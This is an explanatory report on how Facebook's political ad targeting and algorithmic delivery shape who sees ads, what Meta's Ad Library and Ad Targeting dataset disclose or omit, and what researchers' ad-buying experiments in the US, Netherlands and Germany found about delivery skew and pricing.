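# Political ad libraries, algorithmic delivery and disclosure rules for AI-generated political persuasion

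## How a political ad reaches a voter on Facebook

A political ad library is a public, searchable archive of the political ads that an online platform has carried. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, opened one for Facebook in 2018. Now called the Ad Library, it covers all ads on both services and gives extra data on political ones, including a rough breakdown of who saw them. Spending on political ads on Facebook worldwide had exceeded $907 million since May 2018, according to figures from the archive that Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues cited in *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019).

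Suppose a candidate for a state legislature pays for a Facebook ad about the fuel tax, and a reporter finds in the Ad Library that 80% of the people who saw it were men. The candidate may have aimed the ad at people interested in pickup trucks, most of whom are men. Or the candidate may have aimed it at every adult in the district, and Facebook's software may have shown it mostly to men because it predicted that men would click. The Ad Library would show 80% in both cases, so the reporter cannot tell from that figure whether the candidate's targeting or Facebook's software caused the imbalance, or whom to ask about it.

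Ali and colleagues divide the process of showing an ad on Facebook into two phases. In ad creation, the sponsor (the person or organisation on whose behalf the message runs) submits the ad and its settings. In ad delivery, the platform picks the people who see it.

### Ad creation

Under Meta's policy *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, anyone who wants to run political ads must first complete an authorization process. The sponsor then supplies the image or video, the text and the link, and chooses the targeting, the objective and the budget.

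*Targeting* is the group of settings a sponsor uses to specify who may or may not see an ad. The people those settings allow make up the *eligible audience*. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper on discrimination in advertising, lists broad settings such as age, gender, location and language. Finer settings cover interests and behaviour. In 2019 these included political labels that Facebook had inferred. Ali and colleagues could select people with "Likely engagement with US political content (Conservative)", or the liberal equivalent, or people "interested in" a particular candidate. Meta has since removed options that refer to causes, organisations or public figures connected with political affiliation.

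Despite that removal, a sponsor can still target people on its own list. It uploads names, email addresses, phone numbers or other personal details to a tool called Custom Audiences, Facebook matches them to accounts, and the matched people become the eligible audience. North Carolina's public voter records list each voter's party registration, so Ali and colleagues could build one audience of registered Democrats and another of registered Republicans without using Facebook's political labels. A campaign can likewise upload a list of its donors.

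A lookalike audience extends such a list. According to the trade publication Social Media Today, Facebook compares the profiles of people on the list with other profiles to find users who share their interests and traits. This counts as targeting, since the sponsor asked for it and supplied the list. But Facebook's software picks the added users, and the sponsor probably could not say what they have in common. So even before delivery begins, the platform has partly shaped what looks like the sponsor's choice of audience.

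The *objective* is the result that the sponsor asks the platform to maximise. With "Reach", Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as it can for the money. With "Traffic", it looks for the people most likely to click. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, tells advertisers that Meta decides who gets the ad using a more technical setting, the optimization goal. If the sponsor doesn't change the goal, Meta uses a default that matches the objective. A campaign worker who picks "Traffic" has therefore asked for an audience of likely clickers, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about who sees the ad. The goal is separate from the billing, so a sponsor can ask for clicks and still pay for each time the ad appears. When Ali and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2021, the archive did not disclose which objective a sponsor had chosen.

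The sponsor sets the budget last, either per day or for the life of the ad. It may also set a bid, the most it will pay for one result such as a click. Ali and colleagues point out that bids are hard to set well without seeing the auctions, so the natural thing is to enter a budget and let Facebook do the bidding. Facebook does not publish how it spreads the budget across auctions. It then reviews the finished ad. Most of the researchers' own ads passed within half an hour, some took hours, and a few were never approved.

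### Ad delivery

*Delivery* is the platform's automated choice of which eligible people see the ad, and those who see it are the *reached audience*. The platform has to choose because a typical budget runs out long before everyone eligible has seen the ad, other advertisers want the same people, and, as Ali and colleagues note, a platform does not want to swamp its users with ads.

Each time someone scrolls towards a spot where an ad will appear, Meta's system gathers the ads whose targeting includes that person. Meta (2024) described a first step that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, which larger models then rank more carefully. The whole sequence has to finish in under a second, according to Meta (2026). The remaining ads enter an auction, and the one with the highest "total value" takes the spot. Each display of an ad to a person is an *impression*.

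Total value depends partly on the bid. It also depends on the estimated action rate, which is the predicted chance that this particular person will do what the sponsor wants, such as clicking the link. The remaining ingredient is ad quality, a score that Meta's models work out from signs such as how many people hide the ad or whether its language is sensational. In its white paper Meta explains that the auction multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate and takes quality into account. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by engineers at the company, give the remaining detail, which is that quality enters by addition. Put together:

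total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

Multiplying the price a sponsor will pay per click by the chance that a person will click gives a price per showing. If a sponsor will pay $2 for a click and a person has a 1.5% chance of clicking, showing the ad to that person is worth 3 cents to the sponsor on average.

This example auction uses invented numbers. A man in the candidate's district is scrolling, and two ads are still competing to be shown to him, the one about the fuel tax and one from a furniture shop. For simplicity, both have the same quality score, expressed in dollars so that it can be included in the sum.

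| Ad | Bid per click | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Ad quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax | $2.00 | 1.5% | $0.030 | $0.005 | $0.035 |
| Furniture shop | $3.00 | 0.8% | $0.024 | $0.005 | $0.029 |

The candidate wins with a bid a third lower than the shop's because the system predicts that this man is nearly twice as likely to click on the candidate's ad. In an explainer that Social Media Today quoted, Facebook told advertisers that lower bids "often win" when it predicts a better response. Real auctions have many more entrants and are more complex, and Instagram tells its users that it may make adjustments that affect both outcomes and prices. Still, the bid is the only term in the formula that a sponsor can set directly, and many sponsors let Facebook set that too.

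### Why the same settings can reach different people

The next person to scroll is a woman on the same street, who is just as eligible as the man because the candidate asked for every adult in the district. The system estimates a 0.9% chance that she will click on the fuel-tax ad, which makes the ad's total value $0.023. The furniture shop's ad is still at $0.029, so it wins the spot. If this happens over many thousands of openings, the fuel-tax ad reaches mostly men, although the campaign never asked for men.

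*Delivery skew* is a difference of this kind between the make-up of the eligible audience and the reached audience. Timmaraju and colleagues call it "variance" and measure it as the smallest share of an ad's impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two to match. If the eligible audience is half men and the reached audience is 80% men, the variance is 30%. They weight each person in the eligible audience by the number of impressions that person receives, so that a group does not look favoured merely because it spends more time on Facebook. Meta built the measure for housing ads in the United States after settling with the Department of Justice in 2022, as part of a system that adjusts bids to shrink the gap. The calculation requires the make-up of both audiences, which Meta works out for those ads at least.

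Suppose the candidate then replaces the fuel-tax ad with one about childcare and leaves the targeting, objective and budget unchanged. The system now predicts a 1.8% chance of a click from the woman and 0.7% from the man. The new ad beats the same furniture shop's ad for the woman, with a score of $0.041, but loses to it for the man, with a score of $0.019. The audience ends up being mostly women, although the candidate didn't choose that. A reporter who looks up the ad might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the candidate had decided to talk to women about childcare and to men about fuel.

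Content has this effect because it is one of the inputs to the prediction. In the explainer quoted by Social Media Today, Facebook said its models consider factors including the ad's content, the person's behaviour on and off Facebook, and the time of day. The resulting differences can be far larger than in the invented example. Ali and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ads aimed at the same group reached audiences that were over 95% women or under 15% women, depending only on the ads' content.

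Meta also attributes skew to competition between advertisers and differences in how much people use the platform. If shops bid more for women than for men in the weeks before an election, the candidate will lose more auctions for women even when both sexes are equally likely to click. Those bids might then explain part of the reporter's 80%. The predictions about the ad also change while it is running, since Instagram says its models improve as more people view an ad and respond to it. It seems likely that early clicks from men could shift later auctions further towards men, though it is hard to know from outside how much this affects any given ad.

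Choosing the "Reach" objective, which does not optimize for clicks, does not fully solve this problem for a sponsor who wants to reach everyone. Ali and colleagues used that objective for most of their political ads and still paid more to show an ad to people whose politics did not match the ad's.

A candidate might notice a skew between men and women, because Facebook gives sponsors running totals of impressions, people reached, clicks and money spent, broken down by age, gender and location. A campaign worker who opened the gender table would see the 80%. But when Ali and colleagues ran their tests, the statistics had no breakdown by political leaning, so a campaign that hoped to persuade the other side could not see directly that its ads were going mostly to its own. The researchers had to target Democrats and Republicans in separate regions and infer political leaning from where the ads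 were delivered. The sponsor's report also omits the predicted click rates that decided the auctions, so even a sponsor who sees a skew cannot tell from the report what caused it. A campaign that asked for cheap clicks and is getting them also has little reason to investigate.

In these examples a person wrote both ads, and the software only chose who saw them. The ranking models behind Meta's auctions predict how people will respond to ads but don't write them, although Meta has now brought these models to the scale of large language models. A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write an ad about the fuel tax, or fifty versions of one, on request. Given a description of a voter, it can also estimate which version would suit that voter best.

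## What the Ad Library shows and what it cannot show

Anyone can look up a political ad in the Ad Library with a web browser. Researchers who want thousands of ads at once use its API, a channel through which one program requests data from another. Meta's *Archived Ad*, the reference page for that channel, lists every field a request can return. These are the main ones for a political ad in the United States:

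| Field | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| Content | The wording of the ad, and a link to a copy with its images or video |
| Page | The name of the Facebook Page that ran the ad |
| Payer | The name of whoever funded the ad, which the buyer supplies |
| Dates | When the sponsor created the ad, and when it wanted delivery to start and stop |
| Spend | A range, such as $1,000 to $5,000 |
| Impressions | A range, such as 10,000 to 50,000 |
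| Age and gender | The make-up of the reached audience, in six adult age groups and as male, female or unknown |
| Region | The percentage of the reached audience in each state |
| Eligible audience | An estimate of its size, as a range |

The Ad Library breaks down the reached audience by age, gender and region, but gives only a rough size for the eligible audience. The size filters in Meta's *Ad Library API*, the guide to searching the archive, have no boundary above 1 million, so a search cannot distinguish an ad open to 2 million people from one open to every adult in the country. The reporter who found that 80% of the fuel-tax ad's audience were men could therefore learn roughly how many people the candidate's settings allowed, but not whether those settings restricted the audience by gender.

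Some ads also run in several versions with different wording. The archive then lists all the texts but has a single age and gender breakdown for the whole ad, so a reader cannot tell whether men and women saw the same words.

For ads delivered in the UK and the EU, and for political ads delivered in Brazil, Meta also publishes the ages, genders and locations that the sponsor selected. A reporter in São Paulo could check whether a candidate had targeted an ad at men. Even there, the API has no field for interests or uploaded lists. *Threads*, part of an assessment of platform transparency by the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ, found that Meta's library lacked complete targeting criteria in every region it covered. The library also lacked engagement figures, so the public cannot see which groups responded to an ad.

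### What Meta has added since 2018

The American archive begins in May 2018, according to the *Ad Library API Codebook* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2019), which Facebook and academic researchers wrote together. Meta keeps political ads for up to seven years, according to its *Ad Library Tools*, so the earliest ones should have started to disappear from the archive in 2025.

Facebook and Google opened their archives voluntarily while Congress was considering a bill on online political ads. Papakyriakopoulos, Tessono and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* that Facebook's stated aim was to make "advertisers more accountable", and that this aim did not cover the platform's own part in distributing the ads. Given that aim, it is a little odd that Facebook's archive left out most of what advertisers had chosen. It published the result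 of a process shared by the advertiser and the platform under the advertiser's name.

Academics asked for the targeting data missing from the Ad Library. In February 2021, Facebook gave approved researchers the targeting settings for more than 1.65 million political ads from the three months before the 2020 US election, according to the company's announcement, *Increasing Transparency Around US 2020 Elections Ads* (Schiff, 2021). Access was slow for some researchers, including Papakyriakopoulos, who told Digiday that he had applied and was still waiting.

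In May 2022 Meta turned this pilot into a permanent dataset called Ad Targeting. According to Meta's *Overview*, it covers political ads run on Facebook and Instagram since 3 August 2020 in every country where the company has its authorization tools for such ads, and Meta updates it monthly. For each ad it lists the ages, gender, locations and languages the sponsor selected, and any interests, job titles, schools or other categories the sponsor included or excluded. One sample entry in Meta's *Table schema* is an ad for college graduates who also match at least one item on a list that includes wine, golf and organic food. If a sponsor edits an ad's wording or targeting, Meta stores the edited version as a new ad with its own number. Researchers can use that number to match an ad's targeting settings to its delivery figures in the Ad Library, and Meta's guide says that both are necessary for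 "a complete picture".

Meta's *Get access* limits the dataset to people at non-profit universities and research institutions. A data archive at the University of Michigan reviews applications, and approved researchers must work inside Meta's secure system. They pay nothing and may publish their analysis. But Meta paused new applications on 19 December 2025, and its notice of the pause was still up in August 2026. A political scientist who started planning a study of the 2026 midterm elections in spring 2026 could not apply for access.

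The public got a summary instead, also in 2022, which covers all the political ads a Page ran over some period without breaking down the targeting by ad. The Express Tribune's *Facebook-owner Meta to share more political ad targeting data* quotes Meta's example of a Page that ran 2,000 political ads in 30 days and aimed 40% of its spending at people who live in Pennsylvania or people interested in politics. The summary left out ads that had run before its launch, according to the announcement quoted in Social Media Today's *Meta's Adding More Ad Targeting Information to Its Ad Library Listings*. The reporter could learn from it that the candidate had spent a fifth of the month's money on ads aimed only at men, but not whether the fuel-tax ad was one of them.

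### One record, several possible audiences

A short formula shows what is missing. Take any group g, such as men, and let

- t(g) be the group's share of the eligible audience,
- r(g) be its delivery rate, meaning the fraction of eligible people in the group who see the ad,
- d(g) be the group's share of the reached audience.

If N people are eligible, then N × t(g) of them belong to the group, and N × t(g) × r(g) of those see the ad. Dividing by the total number of people who see it, added up over every group h, gives

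d(g) = t(g) r(g) / Σ t(h) r(h)

For each ad, the Ad Library publishes d(g) and an estimate of N. N is the only fact about the eligible audience that American readers get, but it doesn't affect the result because it cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction.

Suppose 65% of the people an ad reached were men. The table shows three ways that could have happened, each with 100,000 people eligible and 10,000 reached. For simplicity, it leaves out people whose gender Meta lists as unknown.

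| Eligible audience | Men reached | Women reached | Men's rate ÷ women's rate | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 men, 35,000 women | 6,500 (10%) | 3,500 (10%) | 1 | 65% men |
| 50,000 men, 50,000 women | 6,500 (13%) | 3,500 (7%) | 1.86 | 65% men |
| 35,000 men, 65,000 women | 6,500 (18.6%) | 3,500 (5.4%) | 3.45 | 65% men |

With 65,000 eligible men, the sponsor's settings explain the whole imbalance, and delivery was even. With equal numbers of men and women eligible, delivery explains all of it. With 35,000 eligible men, the sponsor chose an audience of mostly women, but the ad was delivered mostly to men. A news story saying that the campaign had aimed the ad at men would be right about only the first of these campaigns.

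Outsiders can use the public record to estimate the makeup of an ad's eligible audience only if the ad reached nearly everyone in it, because the few people it missed can't change the proportions much. If an ad reached 90% of its eligible audience, and 65% of the people it reached were men, then men made up between 58.5% and 68.5% of the eligible audience, depending on who the remaining tenth were. If it reached only 5%, with the same share of men among them, the share of men in the eligible audience could be anything from about 3% to 98%. Most political budgets run out well before an ad reaches 90%. For American ads, the archive also publishes impressions rather than the number of people reached, so an outsider would have trouble doing this calculation at all.

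Knowing t(g) would settle a good deal. The formula rearranges to

r(men) / r(women) = [d(men) / d(women)] ÷ [t(men) / t(women)]

so anyone who knew that the eligible audience was half men could work out that an eligible man was 1.86 times as likely to see the ad as an eligible woman. That would be enough to distinguish the three campaigns in the table.

It would not explain the 1.86 ratio, which could come from predicted clicks, rival bids or time spent on Facebook. The sponsor also influences the delivery rates, since it wrote the ad and chose the objective. The ratio therefore measures how unevenly the ad was delivered and should not be read as the platform's share of the blame. Neither the Ad Targeting dataset nor the matching Ad Library table has a column for the objective, the bid or the predicted click rates, so approved researchers cannot use these records to investigate the cause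 further either.

Google's archive had the opposite gap when Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared the two platforms. It showed the ages, genders and locations (down to the zip code) that a political advertiser had selected, but not who had seen the ad. Even if a campaign ran the same ad on both platforms, readers could not pair Google's settings with Facebook's d(g), because each platform has its own users and auctions.

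To estimate what the archives leave out, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues collected more than 800,000 ads from the 2020 US presidential election. They opened advertiser accounts on both platforms, entered settings that imitated those of real political ads, and compared the platforms' estimates of cost and impressions with the ranges in the archives. Their analysis suggested that the platforms charged campaigns different rates to reach particular regions and demographic groups, but the data were too noisy and incomplete for firm conclusions. They argue that platforms should at least publish all the information about costs, impressions and targeting that they already give advertisers. For Facebook, this would reveal the settings behind each ad but not the reasons for uneven delivery, which advertisers don't receive either.

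### Why published settings can still hide the audience

Researchers cannot calculate t(g) from a list of targeting settings alone. If a sponsor chose all adults in Ohio, a researcher also needs to know what share of Facebook's adult users in Ohio are men. If the sponsor chose people interested in pickup trucks, the researcher needs to know the share of men in that group.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate these numbers with Facebook's planning tools for advertisers. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes one such method. The researchers built audiences whose members all shared a political affiliation or a race, then used the tools to measure how common various interests were in each. They did not have to run an ad or pay Facebook.

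This approach does not work when a campaign targets people on a list it has uploaded. The Ad Targeting dataset then has only a "True" in the column for customer lists, so a list of donors and a list of registered Republicans produce the same entry. The dataset does not include the list's length or the age, gender or politics of the people on it.

This can mislead a careful researcher. Suppose the candidate uploads the names of people who signed a petition against the fuel tax, 80% of whom are men, and leaves the gender setting on "all". If Facebook delivers the ad evenly across the list, the audience reached is also 80% men. A researcher with both tables would see that the sponsor had selected all genders and that the ad had reached mostly men. Anyone who overlooked the "True" might conclude that Facebook's software had caused the imbalance, when it came from the campaign's list. A researcher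 who noticed the "True" would have reason to doubt that conclusion, but could not determine t(g).

The dataset also records lookalike audiences only as "True" or "False", so it shows neither the sponsor's list nor the people Facebook added to it. A sponsor can use a list or a lookalike audience to exclude people too, and the dataset records those exclusions the same way. A campaign that excluded every registered Democrat on its list would look the same as one that excluded people who had already donated.

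Meta warns that even a "False" may be wrong for older ads. Before 1 November 2021, it did not track audiences that advertisers deleted after their ads started running, so some ads that used a list are marked "False". Extra columns mark the ads that may be affected. This period includes the 2020 presidential election, for which Facebook first released the data.

The lists themselves contain people's personal details, which is a good reason not to publish them. The make-up of an audience is less sensitive, at least when the audience is large. Meta already calculates this make-up for housing ads in the United States, but leaves it out of both the public archive and the researchers' dataset for political ads.

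### What the sponsor selected and what the sponsor wanted

Even complete settings would be a record of what someone entered on a form, and a sponsor can want an audience without selecting it.

Two candidates could each choose every adult in the district as their audience, the "Traffic" objective and the same budget. One wants the whole district to hear about the fuel tax. The other wants to reach men, so the ad has a picture of a pickup truck and a joke about football. That candidate expects men to click and Facebook's software to then show the ad to more men. Both would have the same settings on file, so the second candidate could truthfully say that the campaign had never targeted men.

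Advertisers commonly rely on the software in this way. Meta's *Audiences Overview*, updated in June 2026, describes a "Broad" approach in which advertisers set basic limits such as location and "rely on our delivery system to find the best people". A sponsor might therefore choose broad settings to reach everyone, or because they have a particular audience in mind and expect the software to find it. A busy campaign worker might also leave the settings broad without thinking about it.

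Narrow targeting settings have a similar problem. An interest in a certain musician or magazine has no obvious connection to politics, but a sponsor may choose it because the people who have it mostly belong to one party or ethnic group. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* studies such stand-ins. Its method can show that an interest is much more common in one group than in another, but not whether a particular sponsor knew that and picked the interest for that reason.

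Evidence about what a sponsor wanted has to come from outside the Ad Library, such as from a strategy memo or a former staff member's testimony. The sponsor's own reports might also help. If a campaign opened the gender table in its reports on the second day, saw that 80% of the audience were men and kept paying for another three weeks, it had at least accepted the result. The Ad Library shows when the ad ran, but not whether anyone looked at that table or what they decided after seeing it.

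### How researchers have read the figures

Academic papers often treat the audience an ad reached as the audience its sponsor chose. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, collected 56,224 ads through the API. They list "target demographic distributions" among the data supplied with each ad, but the API's age and gender figures for Australian ads describe the people reached. From such figures they conclude that 84.7% of party ads targeted a single region, that 85.6% targeted all six adult age groups, and that only 4.8% went exclusively to one gender.

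Some of those conclusions hold despite the mistake in wording. An ad cannot reach people whom its settings exclude, so an ad that reached all six age groups must have been open to all six. Likewise, the candidate had not limited the fuel-tax ad to men, since women made up 20% of its audience. The regional figure is also fairly convincing. If the software had merely shown the ad more often to Queenslanders, a few people in other states would probably have seen it too, so when thousands of impressions all fall in one state, the most likely cause is a location setting.

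The inference fails when a group is merely over-represented. Civelli and colleagues also try a looser test, which counts an ad as targeting a gender if at least 60% of its impressions go to that gender. By that test, 14.2% of the ads targeted women and 12.8% targeted men. But all three campaigns in the table above would count as targeting men, including the one whose eligible audience was 65% women. The researchers cite earlier work on such gaps between the audiences advertisers targeted and the ones they reached.

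Their impression counts by gender also need some care. The API gives a range for total impressions, so they multiply the midpoint by each group's share of the people reached. This assumes that everyone saw the ad equally often. If men saw it three times each and women once, the method would understate men's share of the impressions.

*The Direct Democracy Paradox* (Capozzi, 2025) also treats the audiences reached as evidence of targeting, in this case for 40,000 Swiss ads. The abstract states that centrist and right-wing parties "predominantly target older men" while left-wing parties focus on young women. The odds that a person reached was male were 36% higher for the right-wing Swiss People's Party's ads than for all other ads. Comparing parties with one another sensibly accounts for the general mix of people on Facebook and Instagram in Switzerland, but not for differences in how men and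 women respond to each party's ads.

Researchers can describe the demographic data correctly and still misinterpret them. Brady and Islam (2025), in *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, used a language model to sort 8,047 American ads from October 2024 by topic. In one version of the paper, they explain that the API covers "the users who have seen the ad", but then write that older people in Florida were more likely to be "targeted" with ads about abortion. In a 2026 revision, they caution that the demographic data describe delivery and are not evidence of what advertisers intended.

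In an earlier British study, *Can online political targeting be rendered transparent?*, Mehta and Erickson (2022) examined 234 ad campaigns about Brexit from a 14-day period before the 2019 European Parliament elections. They tested whether the Ad Library could reveal targeting and whether it gave regulators anything useful beyond what British rules already required for offline campaigning. By combining the ads' content, sponsors and demographic reach, they found signs "at a coarse level of detail" that campaigns had used micro-targeting, which means aiming messages at narrow groups of voters. They also concluded that the archive obscured spending, reach and targeting too much to work as a tool of oversight. The second finding is safer than the first, because uneven delivery can produce the same demographic patterns as micro-targeting.

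Researchers with access to both sets of records can avoid much of this. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, studied misleading climate claims in Meta's political and social-issue ads. They took the audience reached from the Ad Library and the audience the advertiser sought from the Ad Targeting dataset, and they clearly distinguish the two. They found that advertisers aimed such claims at left-leaning communities where fossil fuel companies own assets. The dataset can support this finding about places well because it records the locations an advertiser selected, down to the zip code. For an uploaded list of people, it records only "True" to show that a list was used, which would not support a similar claim about their politics.

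## Experiments that separated the algorithm's choice from the advertiser's

Researchers who buy their own ads know the targeting, objective and budget. They can also run two ads with identical settings but different content. Both ads then have the same eligible audience, so apart from chance, any difference in who sees them must arise in delivery.

### Sanders, Trump and a neutral ad

Ali and colleagues spent $13,700 on tests of this kind in 2019. They chose Bernie Sanders, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, and President Donald Trump, a Republican, because each had spent more on Facebook ads than any other major candidate in his party. Most of the ads were copied from the campaigns' own. A control ad only encouraged people to vote and linked to a government website.

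Because Facebook did not break results down by party, the researchers inferred viewers' party from their location. They uploaded a list that combined registered Democrats from around Charlotte and Greensboro with registered Republicans from around Raleigh, Wilmington and other parts of North Carolina. If the ad appeared in Charlotte, a Democrat had seen it. They swapped the parties in a second list, in case people in one region used Facebook more. The researchers trimmed both lists until Facebook's estimates of daily reach were about equal for Democrats and Republicans, then built another pair from different voters. Each of the three ads ran to all four lists at once, from one account, with the "Traffic" objective and a budget of $20 a day.

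About 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad were Democrats, compared with 47% for the neutral ad and 39% for the Trump ad. An eligible Democrat's chance of seeing the ad, relative to an eligible Republican's, was about three and a half times as high for the Sanders ad as for the Trump ad.

The neutral ad provides a baseline for the other two. Democrats on the lists may have used Facebook a little less that week, or other advertisers may have bid more for them, and either would lower the Democratic share for all three ads. Compared with the neutral ad's 47%, the Democratic share was 22 points higher for the Sanders ad and 8 points lower for the Trump ad. The two skews would look closer in size if measured from 50%. The baseline is imperfect because an appeal to vote may itself attract one party more than the other. It shows how Facebook delivered an ad without a candidate in it, which is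 not quite the same as random delivery.

The researchers expected political donors to produce a similar or stronger skew. They used federal records to list people who had given $200 or more to the Sanders or Trump campaign, and added smaller Democratic donors from the filings of ActBlue, a fundraising platform. But the three ads reached statistically indistinguishable shares of Democrats. The researchers speculate that Facebook lacked enough information about these people to predict which ads would interest them. This explanation is slightly odd because donors probably leave more political traces online than the average registered voter. The donor test also used two audiences instead of four, so it was less likely to detect a small skew. Whatever the reason, partisan content does not seem to produce a partisan audience every time.

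To check their explanation, the researchers targeted ads at people whose politics they knew Facebook had inferred, using its labels for likely engagement with liberal or conservative content. The skew reappeared, with liberals making up over 60% of the audience for Democratic ads and 25% for Republican ones. The researchers repeated the test in eight places, from Celina, Ohio, to Slinger, Wisconsin, with issue ads and ads for campaign merchandise. They found a skew every time, though it tended to be weaker when more than 10,000 eligible people used Facebook each day.

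In the first test, the researchers asked Facebook for likely clickers by choosing "Traffic", and that choice may have caused part of the gap between 69% and 39%. The later tests with Facebook's labels used "Reach", which doesn't include that request, and the ads still went mostly to the side that agreed with them.

### The price of reaching the other side

A campaign that wants to persuade its opponents' voters might accept a skew on the first day if the ad eventually reached everyone. Ali and colleagues tested whether it would over a week, with about 34,000 liberals in Michigan and 38,000 conservatives in Michigan and Wisconsin. Each ad had a separate budget of $100 a day for each group. Facebook could show an ad to the same person only once a week, so it had to keep finding new people.

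These are the results for the conservative audience:

| Ad | People reached on the first day | Cost per 1,000 impressions | People reached in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 7,588 | $10.98 | 21,792 |
| Neutral | 6,584 | $12.65 | About 23,000 |
| Sanders | 4,772 | $15.39 | 17,964 |

Showing conservatives the Sanders ad cost 40% more than showing them the Trump ad. The neutral ad's price was between the two, which suggests that Facebook both charged extra for the mismatched ad and discounted the matched one. Facebook told advertisers about the discount at the time, writing that "we subsidize relevant ads in auctions". Among liberals the pattern reversed, and the Trump ad cost more.

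The gap widened after the people who were easiest to reach had seen the ad. Showing the Sanders ad to the first thousand liberals cost about $5, and showing it to the first thousand conservatives cost about $10. Once the ad had reached 10,000 people in each group, reaching the next thousand cost about $15 for liberals and about $37 for conservatives.

Facebook showed the Sanders ad to nearly 18,000 conservatives, but it charged more to reach them, which skews delivery whenever the budget is limited. A rich campaign could pay the extra cost, but a school board candidate probably couldn't and might never learn about it.

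*Into the Unknown* (2026) suggests that advertisers correct a skew by splitting a campaign into several, with a separate budget for each group. Its example is an advertiser on Google whose ads rarely reach people over 65. Ali and colleagues had in effect split their campaign by politics, so the prices they paid also suggest what such a correction could cost a political advertiser.

### An ad that looked partisan only to Facebook

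People react differently to Sanders and Trump, perhaps hiding one ad and sharing the other, and Facebook's models use these reactions to select who sees each ad next. The skew might therefore come from the audience's behaviour during the test rather than from predictions Facebook's software had made beforehand.

To separate these possibilities, Ali and colleagues made an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote, and ran three copies that looked identical. Each copy linked to a different page on a website the researchers controlled. Facebook automatically visits the page an ad links to when reviewing it. When a request came from one of Facebook's internet addresses, their server returned the code of Trump's campaign site, Sanders's campaign site or a voting information page, depending on the copy. It redirected everyone else to the same government page about registering.

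Users therefore had nothing partisan to react to, but Facebook still delivered the ads along partisan lines. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the copy that led Facebook to Sanders's site as with the Trump copy. Among liberals, the Trump copy cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders copy. The most likely cause is that Facebook's software had used the linked page to predict who would find the ad relevant. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper, but the test ran for only two days, and each audience had only about 3,000 to 3,600 daily users.

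Two local candidates could therefore run the same ad about the same road and pay different prices because their websites differ. A reporter comparing the ads' wording and images would see no reason for the price difference.

Reactions may still matter once an ad is running. In the week-long test, ads with a larger share of likes and loves among their reactions tended to cost less, and the researchers accept that engagement can amplify a skew. But engagement doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the neutral ads were cheaper and reached more people even though the mismatched ads were shared more often.

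The researchers repeated some tests from a second account, with budgets from $10 to $100, and with the competing ads running at separate times, and got similar results. But they ran all of the ads themselves, so the figures don't measure how large the skew was for the real Trump or Sanders campaign, which had a long history on the platform and far more money. The test budgets were typical of political ads, since an earlier analysis of the archive had found that 82% cost less than $100.

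Tests like these also cannot reveal a sponsor's motive. Facebook's software would respond the same way to a pickup truck in the fuel-tax ad whether the candidate put it there to attract men or just liked trucks.

### The same ad from different parties

Ali and colleagues kept the advertiser fixed and changed the ad, whereas *The Cost of Reach* varied the advertiser. Before the 2022 Dutch municipal elections, its research team ran 135 ads with identical text, images, settings and daily budgets from the official accounts of three parties, and aimed them at nine audiences. Any systematic price difference between parties had to come from something about the party or its account.

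One party paid 9.24% to 10.74% less than the others per 1,000 people reached. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education were more expensive to reach. The researchers had predicted that parties would pay less to reach audiences "relevant" to them, but the results only partly supported this. Parties therefore don't always pay less to reach their own supporters. Some groups cost more to reach in general, and that alone can skew an ad's audience.

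A larger project, *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, used the same approach before the 2024 European Parliament election. It ran 630 identical ads urging people to vote, through 30 parties in eight countries, for €1 a day each. It measured the cost of reaching 1,000 people, so it gives more direct evidence on whether parties pay equal prices than on whether men and women see the same ads.

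### Comparing German parties' settings with their audiences

The ads researchers buy for experiments are few, and researchers write them. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2024) instead studied ads from real campaigns. They combined data from the Ad Library and the Ad Targeting dataset on 81,549 ads that six German parties and their candidates ran in the three months before the 2021 federal election. The ads cost €9.8 million and received more than 1.1 billion impressions.

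To estimate each party's targeted audience, the researchers averaged the ages and genders the party had selected for its ads, giving more weight to ads it had spent more on. They averaged the audiences the ads reached in the same way. They then measured the gap between the two with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. An age distance of five means moving people by five years on average.

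The last column of this table gives each party's impressions per euro relative to those of the far-right AfD. The figures come from a separate regression that adjusts for each ad's tone, timing and platform and for whether a candidate published it.

| Party | Age distance (years) | Gender distance | Impressions per euro, compared with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.69 | 2.35 | 82 fewer |
| Greens | 6.35 | 6.55 | 149 fewer |
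| SPD (centre-left) | 4.61 | 3.27 | 100 fewer |
| FDP (pro-business liberal) | 5.18 | 7.81 | 21 fewer |
| Union (centre-right) | 5.69 | 7.95 | 91 fewer |
| AfD (far right) | 4.89 | 13.35 | – |

Every party except the AfD reached a younger audience than it had targeted, and every party except the Greens reached fewer women. Compared with the parties' targeting settings, the AfD's ads reached 12.91% more men, while the Greens' ads reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men.

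The weak point is the measure of the targeted audience, which averages the ads' settings instead of counting the eligible people. The article's main text does not explain how an ad open to both genders enters the average. Suppose it counts as half men and half women, but 55% of the eligible users are men. An ad that reached eligible men and women at the same rate would then appear to have a 5-point skew towards men. The parties also used settings that don't mention gender but would change the gender balance of the eligible audience. For example, some ads included or excluded police officers or employees of Ford's German company. Overall, 72.3% of the ads used targeting beyond age, gender and location.

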